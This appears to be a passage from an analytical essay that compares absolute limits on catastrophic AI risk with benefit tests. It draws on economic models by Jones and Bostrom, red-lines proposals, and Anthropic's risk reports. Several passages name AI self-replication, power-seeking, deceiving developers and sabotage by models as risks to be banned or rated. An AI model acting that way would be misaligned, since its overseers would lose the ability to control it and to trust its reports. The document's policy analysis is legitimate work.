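Extinction clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, but the condition about probabilities is more debatable. Sunstein thinks that complete uncertainty is rare and that regulators can usually give a range, such as between 1 and 5 per cent. With a range like that, supporters of limits would not need maximin, since even 1 per cent is ten times the lax limit of 1 in 1,000 used earlier.

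The hardest condition to meet is that people care little about the gains they give up. Sunstein notes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Supporters can answer that most of these gains would come later anyway, but the delay would matter to someone with a fatal illness.

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but attractive in four situations. In the first two, the worst case is either fairly likely or so bad that even a tiny chance of it matters, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis may give the same answer. In the third, very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, and in the fourth, nobody can assign probabilities. In 2024 he added that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, their potential gains are similar,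 and following the rule does not sacrifice much.

He still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he gives AI as an example. His support is useful because he usually favours cost-benefit analysis. But his position falls short of an absolute limit, because he also wants regulators to consider the best cases, which "may promise miracles".

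In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) rejects the strong form of that principle because it gives no guidance. Every choice carries some risk, including inaction, so the principle forbids them all. A limit on developers avoids this problem because it always leaves them one permitted option, which is not to build the model. That option may have dangers of its own.

### Whether avoiding catastrophe could make the future worse

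MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that maxipok can recommend harmful actions. In their main example, small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. Maxipok favours a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but make the future 5 per cent less valuable by permanently entrenching more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity.

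They divide the effect of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the value of the future if humanity does avoid it. With 0 marking the status quo and 1 the proposed action, the change in expected value is

(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀).

The left-hand term is the gain from reducing existential risk, and the right-hand term is the change in how good a surviving future would be. If *K*₀ is 100, the world government adds 1 unit through safety and subtracts 5 through lost freedom and diversity. It eliminates the risk of extinction but leaves the world 4 units worse off overall.

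Maxipok would be a safe guide if nearly all possible futures were either superb or almost worthless, because the right-hand part would then hardly matter. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that they are. A surviving civilisation may never converge on good values, since an immortal dictator could learn what is right and not care. Groups with different values might also divide up the resources of space, some using them well and others badly. MacAskill and Assadi also think an indefinite lock-in of values, institutions or power is at least as likely this century as extinction.

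Several readers defended maxipok in replies to *Against Maxipok*, a forum post that summarised the paper. One objected that a rule of thumb cannot be false and should be judged by whether it gives better answers than other rules. The same reader suggested that most permanent lock-ins that take us away from the best futures would leave the world less than a tenth as good as it could have been, and so would themselves count as existential catastrophes. Another argued that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or procedures to make permanent. This reply seems the most relevant to AI limits, because rivals will need to accept them despite wanting different futures.

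MacAskill and Assadi argue successfully against the view that people should reduce existential risk no matter what they sacrifice. Their example is a much weaker objection to an absolute limit on developers, because a company can keep the Seoul promise simply by holding back. It need not minimise risks already below τ, and nobody has to set up a world government. MacAskill and Assadi also favour holding back in some circumstances. Their suggestions include international agreements on AI regulation and caps on computing power, which might give humanity more time before AI reaches human-level ability across the board. Their objection would apply with full force, though, if a limit could be enforced only through permanent and oppressive global surveillance.

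### The people at risk have not agreed

A developer that releases a dangerous model imposes a risk on billions of people who have no say in the decision and cannot opt out. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, complained in September 2026 that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that "humanity should not have to subject itself to a substantial risk of extinction" because developers do not understand their own technology.

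The benefit test adds up gains and losses across everyone, which can hide who receives them. Model Y from the earlier example has an expected benefit of 50 and an expected loss of 20. If a tenth of humanity receives all the benefit while everyone shares the danger equally, that tenth gains 48 units in expectation and the other nine-tenths together lose 18. The total is still a gain of 30, so the model passes.

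Rawls objected to this kind of sum because he thought each person has an inviolability that "even the welfare of society as a whole cannot override". He gave basic liberties strict, or lexical, priority over economic gains. He was writing about the institutions of a reasonably well-off society, not about dangerous technology, but a supporter of limits can extend his reasoning by pointing out that extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, would end everyone's liberties at once. However, Rawls ranked the liberties themselves, which does not settle what chance of losing them people must accept.

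In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that people have a right not to be exposed to danger by others. An unlimited right would forbid driving, since every driver endangers pedestrians. Hansson therefore accepts an imposed risk if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic can pass this test, because most people both impose the risk and gain from the transport. Frontier AI looks much less fair, because a few companies impose a risk on everyone and there is no guarantee that the gains will be widely shared.

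Hansson's test allows benefits to count only if they reach the people in danger. A developer could in principle pass it by showing that everyone it puts at risk will gain, for example from cheap medicines. The consent argument is therefore strongest against offsetting one person's danger with another person's profit. It excludes benefits altogether only if developers can never show that the gains will be shared fairly.

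Opponents can also reply that patients who would die without a new medicine have not consented to waiting for it. The usual answer is that withholding a benefit differs morally from imposing a danger. People who reject that distinction will probably find the consent argument weak.

### The seller estimates the benefits

A company that judges whether a model's benefits justify its risks also stands to profit from a favourable answer, which can bias its judgement even if it is honest. In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of students bargain over an injured motorcyclist's lawsuit and guess what a judge had awarded. Among pairs who learned which side they were on before reading the case, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who learned it afterwards. Knowing their side seems to have changed how the students read the evidence, even though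 they were paid for accurate guesses.

An inflated benefit estimate can get a model through the benefit test. Suppose a version of Model Y would bring 12 units of benefit, against the same expected loss of 20. It should fail, but it passes if its developer estimates the benefit at 24, double the true figure. An absolute limit would forbid the model either way, because its 0.002 chance of catastrophe exceeds τ.

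In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) adds that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses. He also warns that politicians may delay precautions without good reason when these cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. Company executives face similar incentives, since they see revenue within months while a catastrophe may never come.

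A developer that excludes benefits can still understate risk, so Koessler and colleagues' warning about artificially low estimates still applies. A supporter can reply that outsiders can check risk more easily than benefit, because they can test a model's abilities and try to break its safeguards, but nobody can test today how many diseases it will cure. This reply is fair for weapons-related abilities but weaker for loss of control, where evaluators have much less evidence. The argument therefore supports having someone outside the company estimate the risk, as well as leaving benefits out.

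### A limit open to bargaining

Even an honest executive who could estimate risks and benefits without bias would have a reason to promise in advance to ignore the benefits. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that bargainers can gain by visibly giving up their freedom to concede. For example, a house buyer may get a lower price if the seller knows the buyer cannot pay more. Similarly, investors and product teams have no reason to press for approval from a safety official who cannot approve a model above the risk limit.

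Schelling thought that simple limits hold better than graduated ones. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he observed that "no gas" is a simple rule for poison gas, whereas "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. A developer that promises to accept catastrophic risk only for very large benefits faces similar questions about every model.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why even well-meaning decision-makers may do better if they cannot choose case by case. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. Once people have built there, its best choice is to pay for dams. People know this, so they build. The government makes a sensible choice at each point but still gets the outcome it wanted to avoid. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the best plan at the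 start is no longer the best choice later.

A developer can face the same problem. Suppose its engineers can build either Model Y, with a net expected gain of 30 units, or a safer Model Z. Model Z would bring slightly less benefit, 45 units, but its chance of catastrophe is only 0.0005. Its expected loss is therefore 5 units and its net gain is 40, so it is better for the world. The engineers prefer Y because it would sell better. If the company uses a benefit test and only Y exists when it decides, it compares a gain of 30 with no gain and approves the release. The engineers foresee this and build Y. If the company instead sets a firm limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance of catastrophe, the engineers know it would reject Y, so they build Z.

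The limit helps here only because Model Z is possible and the engineers believe that the company will enforce its rule. If nobody could build Z, the world would lose the 30 units it might have had from Y. If the engineers expected the company to raise τ once Y was finished, they would build Y anyway. The Seoul text allows such changes, so it is a rather weak commitment. We would have to look at companies' past conduct to learn whether they have kept to their limits under pressure, but on this argument a limit works better if somebody other than the company has the power to change it.

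### Who is asking for red lines

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025 to urge governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers define red lines as bans on uses or behaviours that are "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". They want a treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, verification that auditors can check, and an independent body to oversee it. More than 300 prominent figures have signed the call, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.

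The campaign does not endorse any particular red line, but it gives examples of two kinds. Some would ban certain uses of AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons, running mass surveillance, or deploying weapons that kill without meaningful human control. Others would ban developers from building or releasing systems with certain behaviours, such as copying themselves without human authorisation or helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. Six areas of concern came up repeatedly in the campaign's workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety.

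Several of these are grave harms but not catastrophic risks in the sense used here, so the arguments from permanence apply to only part of the list. A government can ban AI-generated images of child abuse absolutely without appealing to extinction, for example, because there is no legitimate benefit to weigh.

Scientists from China and the West had proposed red lines earlier, at a March 2024 meeting in Beijing organised by the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). These covered self-replication and self-improvement without human approval, seeking power, assisting weapons development, serious autonomous cyberattacks, and deceiving developers or regulators about any of these abilities. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* would also require developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, for example through rigorous testing,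 quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, addressed their advice to the Seoul signatories. Their *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes thresholds in eight areas, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, model autonomy, toxicity, discrimination and economic disruption. They advise companies to set "good, not perfect" thresholds now instead of waiting for better data. This is sensible for a first attempt, but it fits awkwardly with a limit that no benefit can override, because companies will have to correct thresholds set on poor evidence.

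Chinese institutions use similar language. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with red lines, which mark intolerable risk, and yellow lines, which give early warning. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and if it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework is looser. According to the OECD.AI post, it recommends avoiding or strictly controlling high-risk applications but is not yet binding.

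Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the Global Call, proposed a numerical limit in December 2025. Commenting on a Future of Life Institute safety ranking of AI companies, he asked for proof that the companies could cut the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. At that rate, the risk over a century would be about one in a million. He complained that companies instead admit to risks of one in ten, one in five or even one in three and can neither justify nor improve those figures.

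United Nations officials have taken up parts of this agenda. Türk called for international red lines in his September speech, and Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent verification and common safety limits. In late November, five weeks before the Global Call's deadline, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he spoke of common baselines for frontier systems, and in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) his only unconditional demands concern the use of force, above all that only humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

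### Banned acts and limits on probability

A government can obey a ban on giving AI authority over nuclear weapons by withholding that authority, without estimating a probability or choosing τ. Bans on specific uses of AI are therefore the easiest red lines to treat as absolute, and they suit Schelling's preference for simple rules. Inspectors may still struggle to catch a government that cheats.

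Bans on behaviour are different because a developer cannot simply decide that its system will never copy itself. It can only gather evidence that this is unlikely. A literal ban requires the probability of the forbidden behaviour to be zero, which testing cannot establish. Regulators must therefore decide how low the probability has to be, and the ban becomes a limit on probability. The OECD.AI post accepts this when it compares red lines to nuclear safety rules, under which operators must prove that failure is extraordinarily unlikely before they start a plant.

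The definition also has to be precise enough to test. The post suggests describing cases that are clearly acceptable and cases that are clearly not, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. This is fairly easy for self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, but harder for power-seeking, because a system may legitimately acquire more computing resources to finish a task.

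The post concedes that even with good definitions, developers of today's large language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within the limits, because nobody understands well enough how the models work and users keep finding ways around their safeguards. It argues that these developers should go back and design systems that they can prove safe. A regulator who applied Russell's number to loss of control would therefore probably have to forbid many of the most capable current models, including some that have never caused serious harm. Supporters accept this consequence because they think safety requirements should depend on what humanity needs, whether or not companies yet know how to meet them.

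## The case for weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

A regulator who forbids every model that nobody can prove safe also gives up whatever good those models would have done, and supporters of a benefit test think the regulator should count that loss. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from illness and old age, and a powerful enough AI system might save some of them. If a company holds the system back, anyone it would have saved will die, though nobody will ever know who they were.

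Drug regulators already weigh benefits against risks. They approve cancer treatments that kill some patients, but they would reject a headache pill with the same side effects. An absolute limit on catastrophic risk ignores benefits, so it would treat an AI that could cure cancer the same as an equally dangerous AI that writes advertising.

The limit may also be too lenient towards the advertising model, as it was towards Model X. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, the earlier example's limit of 1 in 1,000 lets a developer release a trivial product that causes up to eight million deaths in expectation. Ten such products with a risk of 0.0009 each would together carry a risk of almost 1 per cent, yet the limit would allow all ten and forbid a cancer cure with a risk of 0.002. A benefit test would stop all ten. Supporters of limits can answer that they would set τ far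 lower, or that a developer should apply both the limit and the benefit test, but either change would still forbid the cure.

### The break-even probability, counted in lives

Let *G* be the number of lives a model saves if all goes well, and *L* the number lost in a catastrophe. Going ahead saves *G* lives with probability 1 − *p* and costs *L* lives with probability *p*. It therefore saves lives in expectation if

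(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*.

The left-hand side is the expected benefit, *B*, so the break-even probability, *B*/*L*, is *p*\* = *G*/(*G* + *L*). When *G* is tiny compared with *L*, *p*\* is approximately *G*/*L*. If earlier AI would save one million lives and a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, *p*\* is about 1 in 8,000.

About a million people die worldwide every six days, so the benefit could be much larger than a million lives. The table compares three sizes of benefit. Its last column adds the 10<sup>16</sup> future lives in Bostrom's cautious estimate.

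| Lives saved by going ahead | *p*\* if only people alive today count | *p*\* if future generations also count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10 million, roughly a year of cancer deaths | 1 in 800 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 62 million, a year of deaths from all causes | about 1 in 130 | about 1 in 160 million |

Counting years of life instead of lives lowers these figures. If each of the million people saved gains ten years, and each victim of a catastrophe loses forty, *p*\* falls from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 32,000.

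Counting future generations makes a far bigger difference. The last column assumes that AI only brings a cure forward, so people living centuries from now would have had it anyway, but they would never exist if humanity died out. On that assumption, even a year without any deaths would not justify a risk of 1 in 100 million, the annual figure Russell asked for. With stakes this large, a benefit test works much like an absolute limit with a very small τ, because no realistic benefit would change the answer.

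The result is very different if AI also protects future generations. Suppose a model would cut the risk of extinction from other causes, such as engineered pandemics, by one percentage point. The benefit is then 1 per cent of all future lives and the loss is all of them, so the break-even probability is about 1 per cent however many future lives there are. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) compares the yearly background risk to humanity with the one-off risk of launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be "a rational gamble for humanity", though he called any such estimate very speculative. Someone who counts every future life could therefore accept a risk of 1 in 50 or refuse one of 1 in a billion, depending on whether they think AI would make humanity safer from other threats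 or only richer and healthier sooner.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Most of the hoped-for benefits of AI are economic, so a benefit test has to compare money with lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how large an extinction risk would be worth taking for much faster growth.

In his simpler model, society chooses how many years, *T*, to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate *g* and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. After *T* years consumption has grown from *c*₀ to *c*₀e<sup>*gT*</sup>, and humanity has survived with probability e<sup>−δ*T*</sup>. Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which survivors keep the same consumption forever. Society chooses *T* to maximise

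e<sup>−δ*T*</sup> × *N* × *u*(*c*₀e<sup>*gT*</sup>) / ρ,

where *N* is the population, *u*(*c*) is a person's well-being at consumption *c*, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. Death counts as zero well-being. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

δ × *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*).

Here *u*′(*c*) is the extra well-being from a little more consumption, and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. This value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. Society should stop when *v* reaches *g*/δ.

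How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, or how fast extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard formula,

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*<sup>1−γ</sup>/(1 − γ), or *ū* + log *c* when γ = 1.

The constant *ū* makes life better than death, and γ sets the curvature. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so well-being has no upper limit. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and well-being can never rise above *ū*.

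Jones supposes that AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year, five times the historical American rate, at an annual extinction risk of 1 per cent. If γ is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer and carry a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with people 57 per cent richer and a total risk of 4 per cent. If γ is 3, it should stop sooner, at a total risk of 2 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent for any of these values of γ, society should never start. Jones calls both annual risk figures "completely made up". With growth at 10 per cent and *v* at 6, the tipping point is an annual risk of about 1.7 per cent, and nobody can measure the risk from AI that precisely.

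His richer model replaces the annual risk with a single chance of extinction when society adopts the AI. It adds up the discounted well-being of everyone alive at each date and calls the total *U*. Adopting the AI is worthwhile if (1 − *p*) × *U*(with AI) exceeds *U*(without AI), so the break-even probability is

*p*\* = 1 − *U*(without AI) / *U*(with AI).

Jones assumes that, without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With AI, growth rises to 10 per cent or, in the extreme case, consumption immediately becomes infinite. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones sets the discount rate, net of births, at 1 per cent.

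| Curvature, γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

In the middle row, where γ is 2, well-being today is 6 units and the ceiling is 7. Ordinary growth would bring the discounted average to 6.5 even without AI, so infinite wealth adds only half a unit, which gives the row's figure of 1 − 6.5/7, or 7.1 per cent. Longer lives matter more because they add years of well-being, which have no such ceiling. Jones describes deaths avoided and extinction risk as "in the same units".

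Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones discounts the future much less and keeps the death rate unchanged, the break-even probability for infinite consumption falls to 3.1 per cent with γ at 2 and 0.9 per cent with γ at 3. If AI also halves the death rate, the break-even probability rises above 90 per cent for both values of γ. That figure depends partly on population growth, since Jones holds the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent. Both results count additional people as a benefit, which many philosophers would dispute.

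Even the lowest break-even probability in the table, 1.9 per cent, is nineteen times the lax limit of 1 in 1,000, but it applies to a technology that multiplies economic growth by five. Companies decide on individual models, and a model that adds a hundredth of a percentage point to growth would have a far lower break-even probability.

Jones acknowledges that he leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in an extension also called *The AI Dilemma*, added safety progress during a pause and growth that does not depend on AI. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code that had produced his recommended pauses, and the corrected version favours pausing in some cases where the original did not. This gives some support to limits, because a developer can follow one by waiting until the risk falls. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a forum post, questions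 the model's assumption that society can make a collective decision about AI. In practice a handful of companies decide. Binder warned that actors who value only their own survival should accept larger gambles than humanity as a whole would, and that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk.

### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom's early papers gave supporters of limits some of their best arguments, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) reaches much more permissive conclusions. It uses a person-affecting standard, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

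The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *p* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *p* is below about 97 per cent. The break-even formula gives the same result, since the gain is 1,360 years, the loss is 40, and 1,360/1,400 is 97.1 per cent. If AI extended life expectancy only to 60 years, *p*\* would be 33 per cent. If it also made life twice as good, *p*\* would be 67 per cent.

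These figures compare launching immediately with never launching, but hardly anyone wants to wait forever. Bostrom therefore asks how long people should wait while safety research reduces the danger. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *p*₀ the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today. If research removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year, the chance of catastrophe after *t* years is *p*₀e<sup>−*rt*</sup>, with *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). Expected remaining life is then

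*E*(*t*) = (1 − e<sup>−*m*₀*t*</sup>)/*m*₀ + e<sup>−*m*₀*t*</sup> × (1 − *p*₀e<sup>−*rt*</sup>)/*m*₁.

The part before the plus sign is the number of years a person can expect to live before the launch. The rest multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best time to launch is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

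or immediately, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less.

If the initial risk is 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people should wait eight months. If the initial risk is 50 per cent, they should wait over nine years. In Bostrom's tables, discounting future years by 3 per cent lengthens the eight-month wait to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, people should launch at once, and if they value each additional year of a long life somewhat less, they should wait just over a year.

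Rearranging the formula gives the risk people should accept at launch, (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), whenever waiting is worthwhile at all. This risk does not depend on the initial risk. Bostrom's model therefore implies something like its own τ, which depends on how fast researchers are making progress. If they remove 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, people should launch once the risk has fallen to 18.6 per cent. The threshold is 3.4 per cent if they remove half of the remaining risk each year, and 1 per cent if they remove 90 per cent. All of these are far above any limit that a supporter of red lines would accept.

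The answer also depends heavily on the assumed death rate. Bostrom assumes that 1 in 40 people die each year, which would mean 200 million deaths, but his own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 per cent of the population. A rate of 1 in 40 matches an average of 40 remaining years only if people of all ages are equally likely to die, so it overstates deaths during a short delay. With a rate of 0.8 per cent, the same formula extends the eight-month wait to about eleven years and reduces the acceptable risk at launch from 18.6 to about 6 per cent. The true wait would be slightly shorter, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. Even so, the model supports waiting much more strongly than its headline results suggest.

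Bostrom's more elaborate models divide the wait into two stages. He expects safety research to speed up once developers have a finished system to study, so he favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. When he adds safety tests, the launch date depends on the results, and systems that keep failing wait longer. He finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses up its lead to take extra precautions, which resembles the duty to delay in Anthropic's policy when the company is clearly ahead. He warns that broader pauses could drive development underground, move it into military programmes, or become permanent. He stresses that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

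One reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doubted that this caution would help. They expected people to quote the paper as a reason to speed up AI, even though its argument works by "assuming away almost all moral and practical problems". Bostrom replied that he was not defending the person-affecting standard as correct, and that it might deserve one vote among several in a "moral parliament". The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, old enough by Bostrom's reasoning to gain more than most people from an early launch, but he worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

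### Whose gains and losses count

Bostrom's 2003 calculation could justify delays of millions of years, while his 2026 models mostly recommend delays of months or years. The results are consistent because the 2003 calculation counts everyone who might ever live, while the 2026 models count only people alive now. A benefit test cannot settle which result is right, because somebody has to decide whose lives count towards *B* and *L* before calculating them.

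People alive today also have different interests. Jones notes that poor people gain more from extra consumption and so have more reason to gamble, while rich people already have much to lose. Bostrom adds that the old and the sick have less time to wait for safer AI, so his models favour launching sooner if policymakers give extra weight to people who are badly off. He considers the opposing view that a life is complete at around seventy and further years add little. This would favour a much longer wait, because the young would risk losing a normal lifespan and the old would gain little. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people value old age less mainly because of the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which superintelligence might remove.

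Both models also treat a chance of extinction as the same as the certain death of that share of people. In a footnote, Bostrom says his probability can represent the fraction of humanity expected to die. Taken literally, his simplest model would then justify a launch that was certain to kill 96 per cent of people so that the other 4 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Jones concedes that many people would not treat a 10 per cent chance of extinction like the death of 10 per cent of the population, and that their view could justify lower limits on risk. Supporters of a benefit test can respond by adding a separate loss for the end of humanity, or by weighting outcomes according to how evenly people share the gains. Both changes still allow benefits to be weighed against risk, but they make the result depend more on moral judgements that economists cannot measure.

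### When the expected loss has no finite value

A benefit test also needs a finite expected loss. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that the expected loss may not be finite.

The difficulty arises when a distribution has fat tails, which means that outcomes become only slowly less likely as they get worse. Suppose a disaster always does at least 1 unit of harm, and the chance that it does more than *x* units is *x*<sup>−α</sup>. When α is above 1, the average harm is α/(α − 1), which is 2 units when α is 2 and 11 units when α is 1.1. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, because the likelihood of larger disasters falls too slowly to offset their greater harm.

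Weitzman called his result the dismal theorem. People know little about how bad the worst climate outcomes could be, and he argued that learning from limited data leaves the distribution of outcomes with a fat tail. He combined this with a standard utility function in which extra consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. The expected value of one more guaranteed unit of future consumption is then infinite, so under cost-benefit analysis people today should give up almost anything to provide it. Weitzman could make the value finite by setting a floor under consumption, linked to the value people place on survival, but the answer then depended mostly on where he set the floor. He listed runaway computer systems among a few other threats that might have similarly bad worst cases.

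William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of extra consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus doubted the second condition, since people accept small risks of death every day. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), Robert Pindyck showed that the infinite result disappears if the value of extra consumption has a ceiling. With that ceiling, a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify more spending on prevention than a fat-tailed one.

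These replies work quite well for AI if only existing people count. Jones gives death a value of zero, so each person loses a finite amount in extinction, and the total for eight billion people is also finite. The theorem becomes a problem again if future generations count, because nobody knows how many people there might be, and a small chance of an astronomically large population could dominate the average. The possible benefits might then have no finite average either, which would leave *B*/*L* undefined. An analyst can avoid this by capping both benefits and losses, but the caps would largely determine the answer. Weitzman advised analysts to stop presenting such estimates as accurate and objective. That is less drastic than giving up cost-benefit analysis, but it undermines a company's claim to have passed a benefit test by a comfortable margin.

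### Anthropic's risk-benefit determinations

Anthropic has published two of the risk-benefit determinations that its policy requires, and neither resembles the models above.

The first determination is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February. Anthropic rated both the risk of sabotage by its own models and the risk that they would help people make known chemical or biological weapons as very low but not negligible. It rated the risk from automated research as very low and the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. In a two-sentence determination, Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do beneficial things.

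The benefits it counts are mostly those of having Anthropic at the frontier. Anthropic deliberately considers only what it adds beyond the industry as a whole, and groups these contributions under three headings:

- directing AI towards especially useful work, for example through discounts of 70 to 75 per cent for non-profits and research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days;
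- making safety practices cheap enough for other companies to copy;
- informing the public and advising governments, for instance on export controls and California's SB 53.

This is stricter than claiming credit for every medicine AI might discover, since other companies' models might find the same ones. But most of these benefits are much harder to measure than lives saved, because they depend on whether other companies and governments follow Anthropic's example.

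Anthropic did not quantify the total risk or the total benefit, and its verbal ratings cannot substitute for numbers. If "very low" means a 1-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, but at 1 in 1,000 it is eight million. Discounts for non-profits and better safety research might plausibly be worth 8,000 lives, but showing that they are worth eight million would take a much stronger argument. Anthropic also conceded that it may be speeding up less careful developers, and that it did not know whether faster AI development raises or lowers risk overall, an uncertainty that could easily be larger than every other item in the comparison.

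The evidence for the ratings was thin in places. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside assessment, notes that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous ability could no longer distinguish between strong models. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to judge whether its best model could automate research.

The August report covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). By then Anthropic rated all four risks as low, having raised three of the ratings since February. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic still found its models passed the societal cost-benefit test but accepted that the balance could shift as they became more capable. Anthropic thought its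 arguments on misalignment would probably still support a rating of "very low" and described the higher rating as a precaution.

Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists the benefits Anthropic counted this time. They include its delayed release of a model called Mythos Preview, its refusal to allow certain surveillance and weapons uses, its support for state safety laws, its alignment research and its openness about its own mistakes. Mowshowitz thinks these claims have some merit but that Anthropic "cannot be objective" about the conclusion. His list contains no estimate of how much good any of these did.

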